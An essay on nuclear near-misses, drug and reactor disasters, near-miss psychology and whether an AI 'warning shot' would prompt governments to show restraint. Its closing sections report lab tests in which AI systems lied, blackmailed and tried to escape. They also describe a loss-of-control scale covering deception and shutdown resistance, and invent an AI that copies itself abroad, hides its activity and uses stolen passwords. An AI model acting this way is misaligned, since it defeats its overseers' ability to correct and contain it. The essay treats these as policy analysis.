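Later crises suggest that any effect was temporary. Musharraf resigned in August 2008. Three months later, gunmen from a Pakistan-based group killed 166 people in Mumbai. India blamed Pakistani intelligence, and Pakistan denied involvement. After an attack on an Indian army base in 2016, India sent troops across the Line of Control in Kashmir. In 2019, after a suicide bombing killed 40 Indian paramilitary police, Indian aircraft bombed a target in Pakistan itself for the first time since 1971. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Kashmir, the two countries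 fought for four days with aircraft, missiles and drones, and India struck air bases deep inside Pakistan.

Cohen could reply that his model covers states that try to change the territorial status quo, and that India was mostly retaliating. It is also unclear how far Pakistan's leaders controlled the groups that carried out the attacks. But Cohen expects successors to share the original leader's fear, and Pakistan did not dismantle the groups that kept starting crises. India took bigger risks each time. Its leaders may have concluded from earlier crises that they could attack a nuclear-armed neighbour without starting a nuclear war.

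Both countries nevertheless stopped each time before the fighting became a full-scale war. In 2019 Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, returned a captured Indian pilot and appealed for talks. D'Ambruoso quotes his warning against miscalculation "considering the weapons you have and we have". The Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* argues that, in every crisis from 1999 to 2025, leaders were more restrained in their nuclear threats and actions than most people recognise. India and Pakistan have therefore shown some restraint during crises, but much less in avoiding new ones.

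### Whether fear needs an earlier disaster

In all these cases, people already knew what nuclear weapons could do. American bombs had killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the end of 1945. In 1946 *The New Yorker* devoted a whole issue to John Hersey's account of six survivors. Tests of the hydrogen bomb then showed that a single weapon could be a thousand times as powerful as those bombs. The fear of October 1962 may have depended on this knowledge, in which case it came from a disaster as well as a near-miss.

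The best evidence for this is how little explanation these men needed of the danger. Khrushchev had lost sleep over nuclear war eight years before the crisis, and Soviet bomb tests had helped change his mind about whether it was survivable. Brzezinski had only to hear a number of missiles to conclude that his family was about to die. *The Day After* was fiction, but Reagan knew that nuclear weapons were real and that the United States had used two of them on cities. People would need much more imagination to grasp a warning about an unfamiliar technology.

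However, leaders did not need to see the full disaster. Nobody had ever dropped a hydrogen bomb on a city or fought a war with thousands of them, but Kennedy and Khrushchev easily extrapolated from the two smaller bombs dropped on Japan and a series of tests.

Hiroshima did not produce restraint on its own either. The American and Soviet governments both concluded that the weapon was terrible and that they needed it. The American government saw the bombing as part of a victory. Stalin responded within two weeks by setting up a special committee to speed up the Soviet bomb programme, and the first American proposal for international control of atomic energy failed in 1946.

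Every nuclear near-miss with a rival came after Hiroshima, so nuclear history cannot show whether a near-miss would be frightening without an earlier disaster. Medicine, nuclear power and biology offer some comparisons.

### Thalidomide, Chernobyl and Asilomar

On 10 October 1962, six days before he learned of the missiles in Cuba, Kennedy signed a law that tightened drug regulation after the thalidomide disaster. A West German company had begun selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. About 10,000 children, most of them outside the United States, were born with malformed limbs and other injuries.

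The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, distrusted the manufacturer's safety data and refused to approve the drug. Even so, the company gave samples to more than a thousand American doctors for trials, and at least 17 American children were born with injuries. For most of the country it was a near-miss, but newspapers could print photographs of what had happened in Europe. After the *Washington Post* reported Kelsey's story in July 1962, both houses of Congress passed the law without a single vote against it.

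Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, and his bill was in trouble before the thalidomide story appeared. The final law required companies to prove that a drug worked, which had little to do with the disaster. Thalidomide worked as a sedative but had a terrible side effect, and Kelsey had used existing safety rules to stop it. The disaster created support for a proposal Kefauver already had, even though it did not match the problem very well.

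Chernobyl also led quickly to an international agreement. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, governments adopted a convention requiring a country to notify others promptly of a nuclear accident that might spread significant radiation across borders. Here too, officials had a text to work from, because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on notification in 1985, after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

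Three Mile Island released little radiation and caused no immediate deaths, so it was close to being a near-miss. Governments would not accept a binding duty to notify one another of nuclear accidents after it, but they accepted one within months of Chernobyl. Three Mile Island did have a large effect within the United States, where the companies that ran nuclear power stations had set up an institute to inspect one another's plants by the end of 1979. They had watched a very public emergency in which more than 100,000 people left their homes, and every company knew that an accident at one plant could ruin the whole industry.

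The notification convention, like the hotline, required little of the governments that agreed to it. No country had to close a reactor or accept inspectors. After a disaster with victims in several countries, governments agreed quickly on communication but did not adopt a convention on the safety of the plants themselves until 1994.

The strongest evidence that restraint does not require a disaster comes from biology. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals, into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread, so Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to stop certain kinds of experiment until they understood the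 risks better.

About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They also agreed to postpone the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded.

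No engineered organism had injured anyone, and the scientists acted mainly on an argument about what might happen. Their fear had some basis in experience, because SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccines given to millions of people, but those people had not suffered any obvious harm.

The scientists were also in an unusually good position to do so. The people who feared the experiments were the ones carrying them out, they worked in a small number of laboratories, and none of them had to trust a military rival. The pause lasted months, and most of them could expect to go back to work. They also had reason to fear that politicians would write stricter rules if they did nothing. The authorities relaxed the rules within a few years as the experiments proved safer than expected, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret the whole episode.

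### What goes with a response

When a case led to a new policy, the people who could change the policy had usually learned of the danger quickly and believed it was real. Kennedy and Khrushchev did in 1962, and so did Berg's colleagues in 1974. Goldsboro and the Petrov alarm involved dangers at least as real as some that led to reform, but few people knew about them. Publicity can lead to reform even when leaders are not afraid, as it did with thalidomide, because it puts pressure on politicians who were never in danger themselves.

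Reform also came faster when someone had already written a proposal. The hotline, the drug law and the notification convention all built on earlier drafts or guidelines. Each measure also required fairly little sacrifice from those who had to agree to it, or at least did not leave one rival weaker than another. Such terms may matter more than whether anyone died. Hiroshima killed far more people in the short term than Chernobyl, but it led to an arms race, while Chernobyl led to a notification agreement in five months.

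The cases are too few to separate these influences, and they are a biased sample. The disasters behind the drug law and the notification convention are on the list because they led to reform, while other disasters changed little. The bias is probably worse for near-misses, because a disaster leaves victims and relatives who keep demanding a response, whereas a near-miss that changes nothing may not enter the public record for decades. The real share of near-misses that lead to reform is therefore likely even lower than the table suggests.

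During a false alarm in October 1979, Brzezinski's military assistant, Colonel William Odom, got a call at four in the morning reporting a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. He told Brzezinski that it had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The National Security Archive published documents about the call in *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), more than forty years later.

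Governments can also withdraw evidence after publishing it. In 2025, without public notice, the State Department removed 15 pages about Able Archer, including Perroots's memorandum, from the online edition of its official history. The National Security Archive republished the pages that November.

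## What experiments show about learning from near-misses

Secrecy kept many nuclear near-misses from changing anything, but even officials who knew about Goldsboro took comfort that no bomb had ever exploded by accident. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, of Georgetown University's business school, have run experiments to test whether people generally think this way. They found that people who hear about a near-miss often feel safer afterwards, unless something draws their attention to how close it came to disaster.

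### The spacecraft and the rover

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a fictional manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. The manager was short of time, so he went without an outside review and did not investigate a possible design flaw. Everyone read about the same decisions, but with one of three endings:

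- Success: the spacecraft worked normally.
- Near-miss: the flaw caused a problem after launch, but the sun happened to be in a position that allowed the spacecraft to keep sending data.
- Failure: the flaw caused the same problem, the sun was in the wrong position, and the mission was lost.

The participants rated the manager about as highly after the near-miss as after the success, and significantly lower after the failure. But the near-miss differed from the failure only in the position of the sun, which the manager could not control. The near-miss had also revealed a real flaw, and the success had not, so the ratings cannot be defended on the grounds that results reveal something about decisions nobody can observe directly. The NASA staff, who worked with such risks, made the same mistake as the students.

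The second part of the research tested whether near-misses also affect what people do next. Students operated a simulated Mars rover, making daily decisions that could damage its wheels. According to the experiment's online supplement, Dillon and Tinsley gave every student the same data on failures, but only one group read an extra paragraph about earlier near-misses. The students who read that paragraph made riskier choices than those who didn't.

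Dillon and Tinsley explain this by distinguishing the statistical risk a person can calculate from the risk the person feels. Someone can know the correct failure rate and still feel safer after hearing that earlier missions survived. If they are right, an accurate estimate of the danger may not be enough to make a leader cautious.

Dillon, Tinsley and their colleague Matthew Cronin also found the effect when they asked people about floods and hurricanes. People who had experienced a near-miss took fewer precautions, and Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* (2011) reports that this was true of professional risk experts as well as the general public.

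### "It held" and "it almost failed"

A near-miss does not always reassure people. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) distinguishes two ways of interpreting one. In a resilient near-miss, people see a disaster that did not happen and conclude that the house or the machine is strong enough. In a vulnerable near-miss, they see a disaster that almost happened.

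In one experiment, participants imagined that a hurricane was approaching their home and decided whether to leave. Some read that earlier storms had done them no harm. Others read much the same history with a detail showing how easily the storms could have harmed them, such as a tree falling on a neighbour's car. The first group was less willing to take precautions, and the added detail counteracted this. The researchers found the same pattern when they asked about Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and about deep-water oil drilling.

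A small change in the description therefore changed what people chose to do. But a crushed car is also evidence that storms in the area can do serious damage, so a sensible person might respond to it even without psychological bias.

According to *Interpreting Near Misses*, published by AIHA, an American association for workplace health specialists, people who read about a resilient near-miss take fewer precautions than people who read about no near-miss. Those who read about a vulnerable one take about as many. In these experiments, then, the more alarming version mostly offset the false reassurance and added little extra caution.

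Officials have described real nuclear incidents both as evidence that safeguards work and as near-failures. Harold Brown's assurance to President Carter about the false alarms implied that the system had worked, while the weapons expert who reviewed the Goldsboro accident stressed how close the safeguards had come to failing.

Research suggests that near-misses reassure people more often than they alarm them, but AIHA overstates the evidence by calling it "unequivocal." Most of the experiments asked people what they would do in an imaginary situation, and the same few researchers ran many of them. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes a field study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter that had a contrary result. In 1996 Hurricane Bertha threatened South Carolina but struck North Carolina, and Hurricane Fran approached the same coast two months later. Dow and Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect,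 in which people ignore a second warning because the first came to nothing, and did not find one.

Real disasters provide some support for the experiments. Insulating foam had broken off the space shuttle's fuel tank on many flights without destroying a shuttle, and NASA came to treat it as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam made a hole in Columbia's wing during launch, and all seven astronauts died as the shuttle returned to Earth. Tinsley argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2023 that most man-made disasters follow near-misses that organisations failed to learn from. But anyone who looks back from a disaster will find earlier warnings. To know how often organisations ignore them, one would also have to count the near-misses that led someone to fix the problem, and disaster reports don't cover those.

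### How much a near-miss should change someone's mind

A simple calculation shows what people lose when they count a near-miss as a success. Suppose an official thinks a warning system is equally likely to be safe or fragile. In each crisis, a safe system has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, a 5 per cent chance of a near-miss and a 94 per cent chance of a clean outcome. For a fragile system, the chances are 20, 60 and 20 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real system.

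| What the official records | Chance if the system is safe | Chance if it is fragile | New probability that it is fragile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disaster | 1% | 20% | 95% |
| Near-miss | 5% | 60% | 92% |
| Clean outcome | 94% | 20% | 18% |
| Only "no disaster" | 99% | 80% | 45% |

A near-miss is 12 times as likely with a fragile system as with a safe one. The official started from even odds, so the probability that the system is fragile rises to 60 divided by 65, or about 92 per cent. That is nearly as high as it would be after a disaster, so the official could have learned almost as much without anyone dying.

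An official who records only that there was no disaster treats a near-miss the same as a clean outcome. Because a safe system avoids disaster 99 per cent of the time and a fragile one 80 per cent of the time, the official's estimate of the probability that the system is fragile falls slightly, to about 45 per cent, after a near-miss that should have raised it. After five near-misses in a row, each recorded as "no disaster", the estimate falls to about 26 per cent.

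This official has reasoned correctly from a poor record. A system's survival is slightly reassuring, which is why John Mueller's argument from the long absence of nuclear war has some force, but it is a mistake to ignore how the system survived.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that safe systems rarely have near-misses. If small faults are common and good safeguards reliably catch them, a safe system might also have a 60 per cent chance of a near-miss. A near-miss would then be equally likely with either system, so seeing one would not change the odds that the system is safe. This is why Scott Sagan's question about how people caught each failure matters.

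*Heroic saves are near misses* (Chapman, 2026) gives an everyday example from the software industry. At three in the morning, customers cannot log in, and a brilliant engineer fixes in forty minutes what would have taken anyone else hours. Her company thanks her and gives her a bonus, but nobody asks what would have happened if she had been away. People often tell the story of Vasily Arkhipov the same way, without asking what would have happened on B-59 if he had sailed on another submarine.

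### Availability and psychic numbing

Whether a near-miss frightens people also depends on what they can remember or imagine about it. In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, which Cohen uses to explain Khrushchev's faith in his threats. People using it judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because common things are easier to remember, but it misleads people when something is memorable for another reason. In the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and several colleagues asked people to estimate how many Americans died each year from various causes. Respondents thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. Fatal accidents are more dramatic and get more news coverage.

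Availability, the ease with which an event comes to mind, can make people more or less cautious after a near-miss. Major Anderson's death gave Kennedy's advisers a specific and terrible event to remember. After the false alarms of June 1980, most people had nothing to picture except numbers on a screen and the ordinary day that followed.

A second problem is that feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of people in danger, which Slovic calls psychic numbing. One person's death can be deeply upsetting, but the difference between 100,000 deaths and 2 million hardly registers emotionally. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry about how this affects leaders who must make decisions while AI systems supply information faster than they can absorb it. They argue that even accurate information would not solve the problem,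 because a leader can read a correct casualty estimate without feeling what it means. During a crisis, saving troops or ending a war is easy to imagine and emotionally powerful, while ruined harvests and mass starvation seem remote.

Their evidence comes from a survey of 2,957 American adults, which *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports in detail. Participants read about an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States was expected to win. A nuclear strike on an Iranian city would end it sooner and, in most versions, save all the American troops who would otherwise die. Sagan and Benjamin Valentino had devised the scenario to resemble President Truman's choice in 1945. The researchers told about half the participants, chosen at random, that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and told the rest that it would kill 2 million.

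Support for the strike was 31.6 per cent in the first group and 27.6 per cent in the second, although the second strike would kill twenty times as many people. The researchers then let everyone choose between the two strikes. Only 5.1 per cent chose the one that would kill 2 million, but total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40 per cent.

Slovic and Lin take the fall to 5.1 per cent as a sign that direct comparison reduces numbing, but even someone with no feeling for large numbers would choose the smaller strike if it achieved the same result. The rise to 40 per cent is more revealing. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so about 32 per cent of each group should have supported the smaller strike if offered it alone. Adding a much worse option should not have made anyone more willing to use a nuclear weapon, but apparently it did, because 100,000 deaths now looked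 moderate by comparison.

The survey suggests a reason why near-misses have so little emotional effect, although it was not about near-misses. A near-miss has few or no victims, so its seriousness depends on how many people might have died. If people barely feel the difference between 100,000 actual deaths and 2 million, they probably feel even less difference between a near-miss that could have destroyed a city and one that could have destroyed a country.

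### How aviation collects near-misses

Some industries investigate certain near-misses whether or not anyone feels alarmed. *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, describes a near-miss in American nuclear power as an event that raises the risk of damage to the reactor core enough for the regulator to send an inspection team, even if no damage follows.

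Aviation has the best-known system for collecting near-misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

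The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports the next year. The Aviation Safety Reporting System still works in much the same way:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller or other aviation worker sends NASA a report of something that went wrong or nearly did.
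2. NASA analysts read it and may phone the person for more details.
3. They remove names and anything else that could identify the people involved.
4. If the report describes an urgent hazard, they alert the authorities. They also publish reports in a database and a monthly bulletin so that other crews can learn from them.

The regulator normally does not fine pilots or suspend their licences for an accidental violation if they report it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has no power to punish anyone, which makes it easier to trust with the information.

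In 1962 the Soviet submarine commanders and the US Air Force both had reasons to keep quiet about their near-misses. Under NASA's reporting system for aviation, a pilot who nearly hits a mountain has a reason to report it, and crews at other airlines can read the report without learning who was at fault. No comparable system collected nuclear near-misses from both superpowers, and it is hard to see who both sides would have trusted to run one.

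Even so, the system was created only after a crash. The United crew's near-miss had already revealed the danger, but aviation as a whole did nothing about it until 92 people died. Collecting reports also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, then found more than 15,000 occasions since October 2021 when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other around the airport. In 85 of these cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

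### From students to heads of government

The students in the rover experiment could lose only a simulated vehicle and some of their payoff, while Kennedy and Khrushchev thought they might lose their countries. Dillon and Tinsley's results may therefore apply poorly to the two leaders. Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen (2011) make a similar distinction in *How to Avoid Catastrophe*. They write that harrowing escapes, such as a firefighter leaving a building moments before it collapses, "leave us shaken and looking for lessons". They focus mainly on the much more common small failures that cause no immediate harm and attract little attention.

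October 1962 was clearly a frightening escape for Kennedy and Khrushchev. After what had happened to Anderson and Maultsby, neither leader could easily have concluded that the system had simply worked.

Kennedy and Khrushchev also knew beforehand how destructive a nuclear war would be. Sandman (2015), a risk communication specialist, suggests that this kind of knowledge determines how people interpret a near-miss. Those who already know that an activity often causes accidents see a near-miss as a warning, while those who don't know how dangerous it is take it as evidence that the risk is low. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the two leaders fairly well.

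Fear after a personal near-miss can also last much longer than a laboratory experiment. The University at Buffalo's *Survivors' near-miss experiences on 9/11 linked to post-traumatic stress* (2019) describes a study of people who felt that they or someone close to them had narrowly escaped the attacks. One participant's brother-in-law, who worked on the 90th floor of the World Trade Center, had called in sick that day. These people reported sudden, traumatic memories more often, which persisted over three years, and were more likely to have probable post-traumatic stress disorder. Direct exposure to the attacks had a larger effect.

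This makes it more plausible that the fear of October 1962 lasted into 1963, as Cohen's argument requires. But the researchers could not assign near-misses at random, and people who were already distressed may have been more likely to remember a narrow escape or to attach importance to it. Having traumatic memories also doesn't mean that a person will exercise good judgement.

The experiments apply more directly to people who did not share the leaders' fear. An official who read about the crisis afterwards was in much the same position as the participants who rated the spacecraft manager. The official knew what Kennedy had decided and that the crisis had ended well, and could easily credit the outcome to those decisions. Even Johnson's advisers, who had been much closer to the danger, seem to have done this before Vietnam. Pelopidas finds similar overconfidence in France, where leaders had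 little part in managing the crisis.

Experience and expertise do not seem to be enough to prevent these mistakes, since NASA staff and risk professionals made them too. Leaders may be even worse at judging their own near-misses. The participants who rated the fictional manager had nothing to gain by excusing him, but a president who has survived a crisis has an interest in believing that he handled it well.

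Unlike a hurricane, a rival government responds to what people learned from the last crisis, and none of these experiments covers that difference. After a nuclear crisis, each side learns something about how dangerous the weapons are and how the other side behaves under pressure. A government may conclude both that it nearly caused a catastrophe and that its opponent will back down next time.

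## What an AI near-miss would need in order to produce restraint

Some people who fear advanced AI hope for an *AI warning shot*, an event caused by AI that falls short of catastrophe but sharply raises concern about much worse ones. They hope that, like the crisis of October 1962, it would frighten governments into changing what they do.

A near-miss is an event that almost led to disaster, and it becomes a warning shot only if people react to it. If an AI system tries and fails to deceive its developers, some people may see a narrow escape while others see a minor bug that engineers have already fixed. A disaster that does happen can also be a warning shot if it makes people fear a worse one.

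### Whether to expect anything from a warning shot

The hopeful view is that a serious incident might make a treaty or a pause in AI development politically possible, because officials would be responding to something real. Until then, they find it hard to justify costly rules against a danger that has not hurt anyone and sounds like science fiction.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gives this view some support, even though it was not an accident. The chatbot reached 100 million users in two months and made AI an urgent subject for politicians. Several governments set up AI safety institutes, and European legislators amended the AI law they were drafting. But an international summit at Bletchley Park in England produced only a non-binding declaration.

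Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that an AI near-miss would produce much restraint. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone. Its online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?*, points out that AI systems have already lied, resorted to blackmail and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and that most people were unconcerned. The failures were rare and the tests contrived, so they were easy to dismiss. Yudkowsky and Soares think each slightly more competent attempt will seem like old news until one succeeds. They also think a superintelligence would not make a clumsy first attempt, so any warning would have to come from a much weaker system.

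They wrote this in August 2025 and seem to have underestimated how much attention such failures would get, though attention does not always lead to restraint. A year later, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, the historian Garton Ash (2026) reported in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* that more than a thousand people at leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for a deliberate slowdown.

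Yudkowsky and Soares also worry that governments would respond badly. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could argue that they had to build better AI quickly to defend against the next one. After COVID-19, governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, although nobody could rule out a laboratory leak. The United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq after the September 2001 attacks, partly because some officials already wanted to.

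The historian Niall Ferguson, in *AIpocalypse Now* (2026), also distrusts decisions made in alarm, but he considers calls to slow AI down to be the irrational response. People who expect a warning shot to produce the wrong policy may therefore want opposite policies.

Others doubt that governments will act before a disaster. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues come close to this position in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House. They argue that the United States has no reason to bind its AI industry by treaty when it could regulate at home. They also argue that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its companies' training methods and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Rapid progress may therefore have to wait until the harm from inaction is too great to ignore, for example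 after AI failures freeze financial markets. They do not want such a crisis, and they warn that it might lead to bad rules.

Garton Ash considers even this too optimistic. He puts the chance of some AI disaster above 90 per cent, but fears that even an "AI Hiroshima" would not unite people enough to control the danger. He blames competition between companies for profit and between the United States and China for power. An arms race followed the real Hiroshima, which supports his pessimism. But the claim that only a disaster can produce restraint is too strong as a general rule. Biologists restricted their own experiments in the 1970s before anyone was hurt, and Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed on the hotline without a nuclear war.

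Others think that whether a near-miss produces restraint depends mostly on what people have done beforehand. One campaigner for a pause in AI development imagines an AI system that controls hospital equipment and kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have lost interest, and some are debating whether doctors should have kept the patients alive at all. People would see such deaths as a warning about AI only if they already had some idea of what to look for.

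Wilkinson and colleagues also want governments to prepare now by drafting treaties, agreeing on unacceptable risks, giving AI safety institutes formal emergency powers and setting up private diplomatic channels. Chatham House argues that crises usually activate existing mechanisms rather than create new ones. In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) call for work on an international AI agency to begin immediately.

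This last view has the best historical support, including the hotline and the convention on nuclear accidents. But having a draft ready only affects what governments do once they are willing to act. A draft of the limited test ban, for example, was ready almost a year before Khrushchev accepted such a ban.

### Five conditions for an international agreement

A comparison of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 proposes five conditions that make an international agreement more likely after a warning shot:

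- Existing institutions: a body with technical experts and enough diplomatic standing to bring governments together quickly.
- Clear attribution: good evidence of what caused the harm.
- Harm across borders: direct damage to several countries.
- Political alignment: enough common interest to overcome rivalry between governments.
- Available solutions: technical or legal measures that governments can adopt without starting from nothing.

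The ozone layer is the best example of all five. Scientists warned in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals could destroy it, but the chemical industry held off regulation for about ten years. When researchers reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, the United Nations Environment Programme already had a framework for negotiations. The American manufacturer DuPont developed profitable substitutes and came to support regulation. In 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals.

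COVID-19 did far more immediate damage than the Cuban Missile Crisis but led to a weaker agreement. Governments disputed where the virus came from and competed for vaccines. They took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic treaty, which has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

The missile crisis met most of these conditions. A disarmament conference was already meeting in Geneva, the cause of the crisis was clear, and both governments had drafts to work from. The main exception was harm across borders, since the crisis killed very few people. Kennedy and Khrushchev responded to harm they expected. A near-miss can apparently meet this condition if both sides believe strongly enough that the disaster could have happened.

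Four cases, chosen partly because they are famous, cannot show how much each condition matters. Political alignment is also a nearly circular condition, because it is hard to tell whether governments have enough common interest to make an agreement until they have made one.

Chatham House adds that the harm should affect all the major powers equally, so that none can gain from it or blame another. The paper's best example is the 2008 financial crisis, when the large economies faced bank failures at the same time and tightened bank rules. The paper also recommends looking at WannaCry, malicious software that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. An independent researcher stopped it by registering a web address. Britain reorganised how it handles cyberattacks, but little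 new international governance followed.

WannaCry is probably a better guide to a small AI incident than Chernobyl is. It spread through software, crossed borders at once and ended partly by luck. Security specialists could handle it without heads of government, which made the response faster but gave leaders less reason to negotiate.

### How serious the event would have to be

In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose a six-level scale for loss of control, by which they mean that an AI system has gone beyond its authorised limits and its operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. They look for seven kinds of behaviour, including deception, resistance to shutdown and acquiring money or computer access without permission. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published the scale.

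| Level | Typical evidence |
| --- | --- |
| 0: baseline | No sign of these behaviours in research, testing or real use |
| 1: low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2: medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same behaviour |
| 3: high | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more of the behaviours together |
| 4: severe | Widespread incidents, three or more behaviours in one case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm |
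| 5: emergency | Controls have failed, corrections do not work and the harm is large |

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) explains that people can still intervene and correct the problem at Level 3, but may be losing that ability at Level 4. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues, makes a similar distinction by measuring how many people an event affects, and how badly, separately from how difficult the harm is to stop.

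These levels leave a lot to judgement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts several incidents from that summer at Level 2. In one, the institute identified three of the seven behaviours, which matches part of the description of Level 4, though there was no evidence of resulting harm. The institute also complains that other analysts were either very alarmist or too dismissive.

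The scale is meant to help officials decide when to intervene, not to predict what will frighten them. At the lower levels, a head of government still has time to act but little reason to be afraid, and by Level 5, when everyone would be afraid, it might be too late. In October 1962 the danger was extreme but still reversible, because Khrushchev could ship the missiles home. An AI event would need the same combination to produce restraint, and Yudkowsky and Soares think a true superintelligence would never provide it.

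### October 1962 and AI, feature by feature

Kennedy and Khrushchev thought they might lose their countries within days. A president who hears that an AI system has broken into a company's servers has no comparable reason for fear. An attack on the power grid or military communications would be more frightening, especially while it was still under way. In Michael Cohen's model, leaders must also believe they can still affect the outcome. Kennedy and Khrushchev believed this in 1962, but leaders facing an AI system that acts faster than officials can meet might not.

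The missile crisis also frightened both leaders in the same week. An AI accident in one country might look to its rival like someone else's incompetence. The rival might even be encouraged, if the accident showed that its own systems were safer or that the other country would have to slow down.

American photographs left no doubt that the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba. The cause of an AI disaster could be much less clear. After a market crash, investigators might have to decide whether the cause was a flaw in the model, careless use by a bank or deliberate misuse by an attacker. If AI companies have detailed records of what their systems did, the cause could be easier to establish than the origin of a virus, but the company with the records may also be the one at fault.

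In 1962 people knew from Hiroshima and the bomb tests what nuclear weapons could do. Nobody has experienced the worst that AI might do, and experts disagree about whether it is possible. Garton Ash quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who put the probability of human extinction at 50 per cent because he had no idea how to estimate the real number. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. A leader who agrees with Ball could watch a near-miss and not believe that it had nearly led to catastrophe.

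Khrushchev could also end the crisis by removing missiles that people could see. An AI model is a set of files that someone can copy to many places. Data centres and their specialised chips are physical objects, but ordinary businesses also depend on them, and removing them would not erase what their owners had learned.

The United States confirmed the missiles' withdrawal from Cuba by photographing them on the decks of ships, but a photograph of a data centre does not show what its computers are doing. Checking that would probably require the kind of access that China rejects, much as Khrushchev rejected inspectors. In 1963, negotiators avoided the dispute over inspections by banning only the tests that other countries could easily detect. An AI agreement might also have to start with activities that outsiders can observe, even if those are not the most dangerous.

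Finally, the missiles belonged to governments. Their control was imperfect, as the shooting down of Major Anderson showed, but when Khrushchev ordered his officers to dismantle the missiles, they did. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that private companies increasingly control the most advanced AI models and the computers that run them. A government can pass laws or seize equipment, but first it has to find out what the companies have. Companies could also slow down without waiting for a treaty, as the biologists did in 1974, though the biologists had much less money at stake.

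### Two imaginary crises

Two invented cases show how these features might combine. In the first, an AI system escapes its developer's control during a test at an American company. It copies itself to rented computers in several countries, hides what it is doing and uses stolen passwords to get more computing power. After four days, engineers delete every copy they can find, and nobody dies.

In the second, American intelligence agencies report that a Chinese laboratory has an AI system that can design better versions of itself with little human help. Officials think the system may be able to disable American defences within weeks. The president considers negotiation, sabotage and an air strike on the data centre, and China puts its forces on alert. After several days the two governments agree to a temporary halt.

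| Feature | October 1962 | Escaped AI system | Confrontation over an advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders fear for their countries | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Both rivals are afraid at once | Yes | Only if it threatens both | Yes, mainly of each other |
| The cause is clear | Yes | Yes, if the company shares its records | Only if the intelligence is good |
| The worst outcome is known from experience | Yes | No | War is, but an AI catastrophe is not |
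| There is a visible object to withdraw | Yes | No | Only the buildings and chips |
| Others can verify the withdrawal | Mostly | No, a hidden copy might survive | Only with intrusive inspections |
| Governments control the technology | Mostly | No | Partly |

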